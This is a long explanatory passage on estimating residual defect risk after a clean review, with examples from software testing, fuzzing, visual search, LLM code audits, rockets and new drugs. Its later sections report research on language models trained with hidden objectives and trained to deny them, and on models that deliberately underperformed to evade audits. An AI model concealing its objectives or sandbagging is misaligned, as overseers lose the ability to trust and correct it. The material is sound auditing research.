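Suppose a program has ten lines that always run, followed by a choice between two branches of ten lines each. The tests used one branch 99% of the time and the other 1%, but customers use both equally. The ratios of customer use to test use are 1 for the shared lines, about 0.5 for the well-tested branch and 50 for the rarely tested one, so the limit rises 17-fold. A limit of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ failures an hour would become 6.3 × 10⁻⁴. If the tests never entered a branch that customers use, the method would give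 no useful limit.

In the reverse case, where the tests used both branches equally and customers use one of them 99% of the time, the ratios average exactly 1. The limit stays the same because the increase from one branch cancels the decrease from the other. Bishop calls this "fair" testing. In a program made only of independent branches, testers can achieve it by running each branch in proportion to the amount of code it leads to.

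Real programs are seldom so simple, because they contain loops, which may run more often in use than in testing, and shared routines that several branches call. Their branch conditions may also depend on one another. For example, if fair testing required a number to be above 10 in half of the tests and above 20 in nine-tenths of them, no set of tests could do both, since any number above 20 is also above 10. Testing rarely used parts of a program separately can still make the overall mix fairer.

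### When faults are easier to expose

High testability makes a clean run more informative, and Voas and co-authors advised developers to write programs that fail more readily when they contain faults. Bertolino and Strigini showed that this advice can backfire.

They consider tests that imitate real use and a checker that detects every failure. Testability, t, is then also the probability that a faulty program fails on one use. If a program has a prior probability p of being faulty and passes n tests, its expected failure rate is t times the probability that it is still faulty:

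t × p(1 − t)^n / (1 − p + p(1 − t)^n)

This is the formula for a clean run again, with tests in place of hours. For a program with a 90% chance of being faulty that passes 1,000 tests, it gives:

| Failure probability if faulty (t) | Chance that a faulty program passes | Chance that a passing program is faulty | Expected failures per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 89.1% | 0.89 |
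| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 76.8% | 7.7 |
| 1 in 500 | 13.5% | 54.9% | 11.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.04 |

Raising testability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 makes a passing program more likely to be perfect, but also makes the average passing program fail more than eight times as often. The expected failure rate peaks at a testability of about 1 in 477. A developer who started at 1 in 10,000 would have to raise testability to about 1 in 155 just to return the expected failure rate to its starting level.

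Bertolino and Strigini proved that the peak always lies between 1/(n + 1) and 1/((1 − p)n + 1), or between 1 in 1,001 and 1 in 101 in this example. Above the peak, making faults easier to expose lowers the expected failure rate. Running more tests, or starting with a higher chance that the program is perfect, moves the peak to a lower testability. With 100,000 clean tests, the peak would lie below 1 in 10,000, and the same developer would gain from any increase in testability.

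The danger comes only from making the program fail more often in use. Developers can avoid it by making errors visible to testers while protecting users from them. For instance, three separately written versions of a program can run side by side and vote on each answer. If one gives a wrong answer, testers see the disagreement, but the other two outvote it and the user still gets the right answer.

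### A low failure rate or a low chance of any defect

The number of times people will use a product determines whether it is more useful to show that it rarely fails or that it probably has no dangerous defect. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) compares three systems, each with an assumed service life. The table gives the probability that each system never fails, for three failure rates per use.

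| System | Uses in service | θ = 10⁻⁹ | θ = 10⁻⁷ | θ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency protection in a nuclear plant (2 demands a year for 30 years) | 60 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 94% |
| Flight-critical system in an airliner (400 aircraft, 300 flights a year each, 30 years) | 3.6 million | 99.6% | 69.8% | Almost 0 |
| Critical system in a car (1 million cars, 300 trips a year each, 10 years) | 3 billion | 5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

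If the nuclear plant's system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, a failure is unlikely over its whole life. For the airliner, even a rate of one failure in 10 million flights leaves a 30% chance of at least one failure across the fleet. If engineers instead knew that the airliner's system had at most a 10% chance of containing a dangerous defect, the chance of never having a failure would be at least 90%, however many flights the fleet made.

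US aviation guidance requires that catastrophic equipment failures be "not anticipated to occur" during the entire life of an aircraft type. If regulators took that to mean a less than 10% chance of any such failure, anyone arguing from the failure rate would have to show that the system fails less than once in 34 million flights. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 157 million test flights without a failure, more than 40 times as many flights as the fleet will ever make.

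Arguing that a defect is unlikely leaves a serious gap, though, because it doesn't address what happens if the defect exists. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that nobody would accept a 10% chance of a fault that makes 1% of flights fail. At this fleet's rate of about 330 flights a day, such a fault would cause about three failures a day. The Space Shuttle's software originally had a fault that caused an error in more than 1% of start-ups, and the Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to destroy it.

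A modest amount of realistic testing closes much of this gap. About 460 clean test flights are enough to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Combining the two kinds of evidence also works well. If a system has a 10% prior chance of a defect and completes a test period without failure, its chance of surviving another period of the same length is at least 97.4% in the conditional worst case, and its chance of surviving ten such periods is at least 92.7%. With a uniform prior over all failure rates, those chances are only 50% and 9%.

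Most of that advantage comes from the 10% prior, which is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini think such claims are plausible for very simple programs, such as one that checks whether a sensor reading has passed a threshold. Such claims may also be plausible when engineers have proved that a particular kind of dangerous behaviour can't happen. For most large programs, the chance of perfection is negligible. Bishop and Bloomfield suggest that it may be wise to plan tests as if one defect were certainly present, even when engineers strongly believe there is none.

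A single failure also invalidates the argument, since it proves that a defect exists. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength. If a product believed to be almost free of design faults fails, its makers would normally withdraw it and look for the cause, and they should have to make a new case for its safety.

### What the next automated test might reveal

Security researchers often test programs with a *fuzzer*, a tool that generates enormous numbers of inputs and detects crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes using a method from ecology to estimate how much a fuzzer has yet to find. Ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a species they have not seen. Böhme treats each input as an insect and its path through the program as its species.

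He calls the chance that the next input reveals something new the *discovery probability*. He estimates it by dividing the number of paths that exactly one input has taken by the total number of inputs. This is the Good–Turing estimate. It works because, if the inputs are independent, any of them could equally well have come last. The last input would have revealed a new path only if no other input took the same one, so the share of inputs that took a unique path is a good estimate of the discovery probability.

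Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many web browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated discovery probability was about 7 × 10⁻⁶. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 such paths remained and the estimate had fallen to 8 × 10⁻⁷. The fuzzer would then need about 1.3 million more inputs to find one new path. A cruder estimate based on the time since the last discovery could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

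Böhme uses the ecologists' term *sample coverage* for 1 minus the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next input will take a path the fuzzer has already seen. Sample coverage was above 99.9999% after 24 hours, but it is different from coverage in the sense of 1 − m. If the library has a defect that one input in a billion would trigger, a run of 124.8 million inputs has only a 12% chance of triggering it, so 1 − m for that defect is 12%.

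He treats the discovery probability as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability, because a new kind of crash would also count as a new species. This limit is loose. The fuzzer had found no crashes in 124.8 million inputs, and if those inputs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the crash rate at 1 in 42 million, about thirty times lower than the discovery probability. The discovery probability is more useful for deciding whether to continue fuzzing. Over a full week, the fuzzer found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths and still no crash.

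### Can ecologists' methods count vulnerabilities?

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, thinks that ecological statistics do not carry over to fuzzing. An ecologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. Spring objects that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. He also objects that the method needs independent samples, and the results of running a program are not independent. If a fuzzer runs for 300 hours and finds nothing, he says it is unclear what to conclude about the remaining vulnerabilities.

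His first objection has little force against the discovery probability, because the fuzzer identifies paths automatically and, if there have been no crashes, nobody has to decide which crashes are the same. The definition of a path still matters, because finer distinctions usually produce more paths that appear only once. AFL groups similar paths together, so its estimate applies to those groups.

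The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that did something interesting, so a single discovery can lead to many others. Böhme acknowledges this bias but found, in a total of 8.2 months of tests on six programs, that it shrank as the runs got longer. In the libjpeg-turbo run, a related formula predicted that the share of program statements the fuzzer had reached would rise from 70.5% after ten minutes to 71.7% after fifteen, but it rose to 83.3%. Later predictions were much closer, most within one percentage point. The estimates seem reasonable for a long, settled run, but they can't predict a sudden breakthrough.

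Spring also argues that the supply of vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited. His main reason is Alan Turing's proof that no method can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. According to Spring, a method for identifying every vulnerable state would also solve that problem, so it can't exist. He adds that a program using 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10 to the power of 8.4 billion possible states, far too many to check one by one.

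These arguments show that nobody can expect to list every vulnerability in every program, but not that any particular program has infinitely many. Spring accepts that engineers can sometimes prove that a specific program lacks a specific kind of flaw. Even if a program did have infinitely many vulnerabilities, the probability of discovering one could still be tiny. If one input in a million triggered the first vulnerability, one in 2 million the second, one in 4 million the third, and so on for ever, a random input would have at most a two in a million chance of triggering any of them.

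A low discovery probability is much less reassuring when someone is deliberately looking for a defect to exploit. Böhme's estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer could generate from its starting files. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the guarantee to attackers who have no more resources than the assessor and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. An attacker who reads the source code and works out which input would break it may need only one attempt, even if a fuzzer would need a billion.

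## Experiments with planted defects

Experimenters can measure the miss probability, m, directly. They plant known defects in material, give it to reviewers who don't know which items are defective, and count the misses. If reviewers miss 15 of 50 planted defects, the estimate of m is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 45%. If they miss none, m could still be as high as 6%, the upper 95% confidence limit given by the rule of three.

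The material must also include sound items, so that the experiment measures the false-alarm rate, f, as well.

These figures hold only for defects like the planted ones, and only if reviewers work the same way outside the experiment. Psychologists have found that people often work differently, because defects are much rarer in real reviews than in most experiments.

### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a target, such as a tool, in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% of the images did, they missed 30%, according to the later paper *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

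The formula for r treats the prior and the miss probability, m, as separate inputs, but in this experiment lowering the prior raised m. Suppose that 1% of bags at an airport contain a weapon and that screeners raise no false alarms. An assessor who measured m in a trial where half the bags contained weapons would get 7%, and would calculate that 0.07% of the bags that pass contain a weapon. At the airport's lower prior, m would be 30% and the correct figure would be 0.30%, more than four times as high.

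A passed bag is still safer where weapons are rare. If half of all bags contained a weapon and screeners missed only 7% of the weapons, 6.5% of the passed bags would contain one.

The usual explanation for the effect is that people stop searching sooner. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, observers who rarely see a target inspect less of each image before deciding that it contains none. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* adds that they become more reluctant to report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms make a clean result slightly more informative, but not enough to offset the extra misses. If rarity cut false alarms from 20% to zero while raising the miss rate m from 7% to 30%, the remaining probability for a bag with a 1% prior would still rise from 0.09% to 0.30%.

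Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that many of these misses were slips. Their observers had become used to answering "nothing there" and did so too quickly, but they could catch their mistakes if the experiment let them change their last answer. A radiologist who can go back to a scan might therefore miss far fewer targets than a laboratory volunteer who cannot change an answer.

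*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work. Both conditions used the same cases, so differences in how hard the cancers were to see can't explain the result, though a test session also differs from normal work in other ways.

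*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Neither figure isolates the effect of rarity, because some targets are hard to see even when they are common. But even a 30% miss rate can leave a low probability that a target is present after a clean result. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the expected prevalence in North American screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. If radiologists miss 30% of them, then ignoring false alarms, a clean mammogram lowers a woman's chance of having cancer from about 1 in 290 to about 1 in 950.

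Researchers have had little success reducing the effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as particularly stubborn. *Individual differences* reports that Wolfe and co-workers tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers working together. The only one that helped observers find more of the rare targets was to give them short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned whether their answers were right. This also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that continually planting known cases in the normal breast screening workload did not improve detection over having the images screened twice.

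One kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from a security-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, relate this to mammography, where one marker of possible cancer appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases.

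An overall miss rate can hide this difference. Suppose 90% of defects are of familiar kinds, which reviewers catch 92% of the time, and 10% are of very rare kinds, which they catch 27% of the time. Reviewers then miss 14.5% of all defects, but about half of the missed defects are of the rare kinds.

### Automated inspection of code

An experimenter can also use defects that arose naturally, if there is an independent way to know where they are. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* did this for software inspection, with language models as the inspectors. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote two short Python programs for each of 540 problems. It could see some of the tests for each problem, but a larger set was hidden. Of the 1,020 programs that passed the visible tests, 110 failed the hidden ones and counted as defective, so the prior probability of a defect was 10.8%.

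Other models then reviewed all 110 defective programs and a random 150 of the sound ones. They read each program with its problem description and visible tests, then decided whether to block it. When a program was read more than once, it counted as flagged if any reading blocked it. The last column of the table shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to the measured rates.

| Auditor | Readings | Defective programs flagged | Sound programs flagged | Chance of a defect after a clean result |
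|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 10.7% | 4.5% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 10.8% |
| Three models combined | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with an added instruction | 8 | 60.9% | 36.7% | 6.9% |

Each of these audits leaves more than half of the original risk. The twenty combined readings catch far more defects than eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra, but they also flag more than twice as many sound programs, so a clean result is only slightly more reassuring. Adding one sentence to the auditor's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests don't cover, reduced the risk more than adding readings did.

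The detection rates of individual auditors ranged from 3.6% to 32.7%, but much of that spread reflects how serious a problem had to be before the auditor blocked a program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reported problems but graded them as advisory. If any finding counts as a flag, the model catches 59.1% of defects and flags 34.0% of sound programs, and a clean result lowers the chance of a defect to 7.0% instead of leaving it at 10.8%. The audit software ran the Claude models at a setting that makes repeated readings nearly identical, which may be why repetition hardly helped them. The researchers noticed the setting only after the runs.

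These detection rates apply to a difficult set of defects, because every program had already passed the visible tests. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Terra's 30.0% rate runs from 20% to 41%.

### How many readings are enough?

If every defect had the same 10.7% chance of being caught in each reading, eight independent readings would catch 60% of them. GPT-5.6 Terra caught only 30%, so some defects must be much harder to find than others.

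Many of the missed defects may have a small chance of detection in each reading, which would explain this better than a shared blind spot. Fitting the blind-spot formula to the results for one and eight readings gives a blind spot of about 69% of the defects. The eighth reading would then have added only 0.6 percentage points to the share caught, but it added 1.9.

Twenty readings by three models left 57 of the 110 defects unflagged. If each independent reading had a 5% chance of detecting a given defect, the miss rate after twenty readings would be 36%, as calculated earlier. About 39 of the 110 defects would then be missed, even though all of them could be found. Getting the miss rate below 5% would take 59 readings.

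The actual twenty readings were not all independent, because eight came from a model that gave nearly the same reading each time. The paper suggests that they were roughly equivalent to thirteen independent readings. If each of those had a 5% chance of catching a given defect, together they would miss about 56 of the 110 defects, and 57 escaped. The real defects were not all equally hard to find, but one can't conclude from the number of escapes alone that any were undetectable. Extending the audit to six models and forty readings reduced the number of unflagged defects from 57 to 32.

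### Defects the specification didn't settle

Two language models classified the 57 defects that the first twenty readings had missed. They agreed that in 44 cases (77%), the written description did not determine the answer that the hidden tests expected. The descriptions of these weakly constrained designs had a median length of 41 words, and an auditor could read one closely and still have no reason to prefer the expected answer to the program's.

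Defects can be detected even when the description is ambiguous. The raters judged the description ambiguous for 68 of the 110 defects. Forty readings missed 25 of those 68 (37%), compared with 7 of the other 42 (17%).

Some of the auditors' misses are arguably faults in the benchmark, because a program that follows a reasonable reading of its description isn't defective. The distinction may not matter to someone relying on the program, though, because if they needed the answer that the hidden tests expected, the program will still do the wrong thing.

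The 77% figure is not very secure. An earlier classification of the same 57 defects attributed 46 of them to inputs that the visible tests did not cover, and the result reversed when the raters, categories and order of questions changed. An AI agent designed, ran and wrote up these studies under the direction of their author, Zhaohe Dong. It was also one of the two raters, and no human did any of the rating.

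A follow-up experiment changed the descriptions. For 32 of the missed defects, a model added a rule that tried to settle the unclear case, and an auditor read the same programs again. The auditor correctly diagnosed 9 of the 32, compared with none when the description was unchanged or the added text was irrelevant. The added rule contradicted the hidden tests for exactly the 23 defects that the auditor failed to diagnose. This suggests that a clearer specification can lower m, but the nine successes came from only five problems, and a test that allows for this gives a p-value of 0.06.

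### When planted defects are easier to find

Researchers have long worried that planted defects differ from real ones. Bertolino and Strigini discuss estimating testability by seeding a program with simple faults, each affecting one statement or part of one. They call this method untrustworthy for complex software, because nobody knows what the real faults are like or how often each kind occurs. Some seeded faults would be so obvious that a programmer would already have fixed them. Many failures in large, mature systems come from subtle faults that are hard to imitate, such as a mismatch between two modules or one module interfering with another's data. If reviewers find the planted faults more easily than the real ones, the experiment will underestimate m.

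Two real faults can also hide each other, so that together they cause failures less often than either would alone. An experimenter who plants faults one at a time will never see this. Bertolino and Strigini are more optimistic about small procedures, where simple alterations may resemble real mistakes.

Estimating how many defects remain from the share of planted defects caught can give a figure that is far too low. In the study of automated code audits, eight readings flagged 90 of 92 planted defects, but the same number of readings by the same auditor flagged only 33 of 110 natural defects. A project manager who assumed that the auditor had also caught 98% of the natural defects would estimate that fewer than one remained, when the actual number was 77.

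Most of this gap may have other causes. The two sets came from different programming problems, and the natural defects were the ones that had survived the visible tests. The researchers also rejected some planted defects that failed their checks, and the auditor flagged only 31 of 40 rejected defects. The comparison shows how badly a planted set can misrepresent the defects that matter, but it doesn't measure how much easier planted defects are to find in general.

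Even within a planted set, m can depend entirely on the kind of defect. In another of these studies, the researchers planted errors in reports of scientific results. An automatic check traced each reported number back to its source. It flagged all 49 reports in which the documents disagreed and none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. The researchers would have estimated m at zero if they had planted only the first kind of error, and at 100% if they had planted only the second. A language model, which often worked out the results itself, flagged 23 of the 25 reports that the check missed.

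Experimenters can also be wrong about which items are sound. The language model flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean reports, an apparent false-alarm rate of 16%. When the researchers read its reasons, they found that eight of the flags identified mistakes they had made while preparing the reports. The other four, or 5% of the 74, were false alarms.

### A game with a hidden objective

AI companies want to know whether a model has learned an objective that its makers did not intend. Since nobody has a collection of confirmed, naturally occurring examples, researchers train models to have hidden objectives and ask other people to find them.

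Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game of this kind. The researchers taught a model about 52 fictional biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, even in an omelette. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, and it went on to exploit others it had only been taught about. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and the researchers also trained it not to admit this.

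Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three identified the objective and the list of biases. Those three could examine a sample of the training data, which included documents describing the biases. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. One researcher on the fastest team found the crucial documents in 90 minutes using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret.

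Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions about the teams' relative performance, and four teams are too few to support them. Three of the four succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval for coverage of about 19% to 99%. Even if access to the data made no difference, there was a one in four chance that a single failing team would be the one without access.

The teams in the game also knew that something was wrong with the model, and the organisers gave them one example of its bad behaviour to explain. Reviewers of a real model have no such starting point and might reasonably stop looking after finding nothing. They also cannot count on a small set of documents that explains the whole problem.

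### AuditBench

A larger experiment can separate the effect of the auditing method from the effect of the defect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with openly available weights. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour by training some copies on documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour, which made 56 models in all.

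Sheshadri and colleagues found that this second step made models much less likely to admit their behaviour when asked directly. Models trained on documents admitted it in response to about 51% of test prompts before the step, and about 2% after the stronger of the two methods. For models trained on conversations, the rate fell from about 9% to 1%.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with up to ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The table gives the average success rate over all 56 models for a selection of tools. With each tool, the agent could also hold ordinary conversations with the model.

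| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts with the start of the model's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated program that holds test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

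A second language model wrote the prompts for the three most successful methods. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same methods succeeded only about 35% of the time, no better than conversation alone. In two-thirds of the investigations where the agent could ask the model to continue plain text, it never did. A measured m therefore depends on both the reviewer and the tool, and someone who knows only how well the tool can work may greatly overestimate coverage.

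Bad leads can also waste an auditor's time. Petri's results raised successes in finding one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, from 17 to 41 out of 64 investigations. But they lowered successes for another, excessive concern for animal welfare, from 60 to 37. Agents that read Petri's summaries spent less effort questioning the model themselves and often pursued suspicions unrelated to the planted behaviour, such as a wish for self-preservation.

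The type of model mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group, models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against admitting their hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% of investigations of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. If we treat these success rates as coverage and assume that 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, the chance that a model still has one after a clean result is 5.1% in the easiest group and 8.0% in the hardest.

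These figures are not quite coverage, though. Every model contained a planted behaviour, and the agent always had to guess and could not report that a model was sound, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. Allowing ten guesses also made success easier, and a reviewer who named ten possible problems in every model would not be much use.

Real hidden behaviours may be harder to detect than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while behaviour that develops during ordinary training could be more diffuse. They say nobody knows which of their training methods best represents future models, so success with one kind of planted behaviour can create false confidence.

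### Can tests of behaviour rule out a hidden objective?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests, however well designed, cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective throughout testing will produce the same record as a model that never had one. They accept that such tests work for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased in a specified way, but say that ruling out a hidden objective also requires evidence from inside the model.

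A clean result is no evidence against a perfectly concealed objective, but some hidden objectives may be imperfectly concealed. If 10% of models have a hidden objective and half of those conceal it perfectly, clean behavioural tests can lower the probability that a model has one from 10% to 5.3% at best. This probability therefore has a floor, but its height is unknown because nobody knows what share of hidden objectives would be perfectly concealed.

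AuditBench's most successful methods used only the models' outputs, but this does not contradict Seth and Sankarapu, who have in mind models that stop a behaviour whenever someone might be testing them. Sheshadri and colleagues instead trained the AuditBench models not to admit their behaviour, and all 56 still displayed it in suitable situations. The model in Anthropic's game also put chocolate in recipes while the teams were watching. A 2025 auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite came closer to testing the models Seth and Sankarapu describe, and it supports them. Access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

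The case for looking inside the model is weaker than Seth and Sankarapu suggest. They write that teams with interpretability tools did much better in Anthropic's game than the team without access to the training data. Anthropic attributes the difference to the data, and found that an ordinary search could locate the crucial documents just as well as the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had an advantage only in a harder case. When the researchers searched for documents similar to a chocolate omelette recipe, they found only more recipes, but the model's internal activity while writing the recipe also pointed to reward-model biases.

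In AuditBench, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against admissions, the agent was slightly less successful with these tools than with conversation alone. The agent may have used the tools badly, as it did with some of the others, so this result doesn't prove that the information was missing. But a reviewer who can't turn internal access into correct findings gains no coverage from it.

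Seth and Sankarapu's best evidence comes from *linear probes*, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If a probe detected 95% of hidden objectives, a clean result would reduce a 10% prior probability of a hidden objective to 0.6%. But researchers could measure those rates only because they already knew which responses were deceptive. An objective that arises by accident in training may not produce the same internal pattern, just as a subtle software fault may not resemble a planted one.

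Seth and Sankarapu call this kind of worry the strongest objection to their proposal. They would require three kinds of internal evidence to agree: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Agreement would be more convincing than any one result, provided the three don't all miss the same problem. They want to try this in a voluntary pilot. If independent examiners can't reproduce the evidence, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

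## Records of designs that passed review

Experiments with planted defects measure the miss probability, m, while a record of approved products gives a direct estimate of the remaining probability, r. If regulators approved 400 designs of one kind and 8 later proved defective, r is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 3.9%. An assessor can apply this figure to the next design without knowing p or m, provided the design resembles the earlier ones and goes through the same review.

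If the next review will be different, the assessor also needs p. Records seldom include the designs that reviewers rejected, but the assessor can estimate their number if m is known. If the reviewers miss 20% of defects, the 8 that escaped imply 40 defective designs, of which the reviewers caught 32. Assuming no false alarms, they saw 432 designs, so p was 40 out of 432, or 9.3%. A review that missed only 5% of defects would have passed 2 of the 40, and r would have been 0.5%.

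The answer depends heavily on m. If the reviewers miss 80% of defects, the same 8 escapes came from only 10 defective designs out of 402, a prior of 2.5%. The better review would then have left an r of 0.13%. A low r can come from careful reviewers or good designers, and the approved designs alone aren't enough to tell which.

### First flights of new rockets

Someone has to clear every rocket before it flies, so a launch failure usually means a problem got past a review. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, counted failures on the first two flights of new American launch vehicles from 1980 to 2017. New vehicles included completely new designs and major modifications, such as a new engine. The study covered only vehicles from developers who already had at least five successful launches. Of the 151 flights, 15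 failed, or about 1 in 10, with a 90% confidence interval from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7.

Cross and Vesely found that failures became less common over a rocket's first ten flights and then occurred more or less at random. For a hypothetical two-stage rocket with five liquid-fuelled engines and two solid-fuelled motors, they estimate a 13.4% chance of failure on the first flight. If the first ten flights all succeed, the estimate falls to 1.3%, or 1 in 75. This lower figure is a calculation, not an observed failure rate among mature rockets.

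They also report that engineers' risk models have predicted far fewer early failures than happened. Such models usually describe a mature vehicle, whose makers have already found and corrected many of its problems. A new vehicle may still have design errors, faulty parts and assembly mistakes. Developers can do only limited testing of a complete rocket on the ground, so errors that affect the whole system may first appear in flight.

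Part of the gap between new and mature rockets could be a selection effect. Suppose 20 out of 100 new models have a defect that makes half of their flights fail, while the other 80 are soundly designed but have a 1% chance of a random failure on each flight. About 11% of first flights would fail. Among the models that completed ten flights without a failure, hardly any would have the defect, and only about 1% would fail on the next flight. The failure rate would fall about tenfold without any improvement to the rockets.

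Even then, the reviews before the first flight would have passed the defective models along with the sound ones. But later reviews had more information, since engineers clearing an eleventh flight have data from the first ten. Differences in the rockets' complexity or in when they flew might also explain some of the gap. Inexperienced companies can't explain it, because Cross and Vesely left them out.

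The failure rate of 1 in 10 is also not an estimate of r, because a rocket with a serious defect may survive its first two flights. If defective rockets failed on half of their flights and other rockets never failed, a 10% failure rate would mean that 20% of new rockets had a defect.

US regulators require companies to use such records. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company whose vehicle has flown fewer than twice must base its failure estimate on all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". After two flights, the estimate must account for the vehicle's own results, including anomalies. Two successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a vehicle that failed 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding twice. A sensible estimate at that point must therefore still draw on the record of other rockets.

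A new rocket often contains old parts, whose records can also help in estimating its chance of failure. *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, advises companies to divide a flight into events, such as the separation of a stage, and estimate the chance of failure in each from flight history. Cross and Vesely do something similar with components. On the first two flights, upper-stage engines failed about 2% of the time and first-stage engines about 1%. If their imaginary rocket used proven solid motors and upper-stage engines, along with the proven steering equipment that goes with them, its estimated chance of failure on the first flight would fall from 13.4% to 9.0%.

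They would also give credit for a good assurance programme, the checks and tests that a developer carries out before launch. An average programme would earn no credit, but one that finds and corrects every hidden defect could count as ten successful flights, which would lower the estimate to 1.3%. The size of the credit is a judgement about how much the review covered, so a tenfold difference in the estimate can depend on a number that isn't in the flight record.

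### New drugs after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, tracked the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, after a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% of the drugs had had at least one new safety event. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports a total of 123 events. These were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on a drug's label) and 59 safety communications to doctors and the public. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

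r is 32% if a defect is any risk that the FDA later considered serious enough to announce, and 1.4% if only a withdrawal counts. Most of the affected drugs stayed on the market with a new warning, so 32% is not the share that the FDA should have rejected.

Many of these discoveries are unsurprising because the trials before approval are small and short. According to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, a side effect that does not appear among 1,000 patients could still affect up to 1 in 333. A side effect that harms 1 patient in 5,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing in a trial of 1,000, but would harm about 200 people if a million took the drug. A six-month trial will also miss a side effect that takes a year to develop, however many patients take part.

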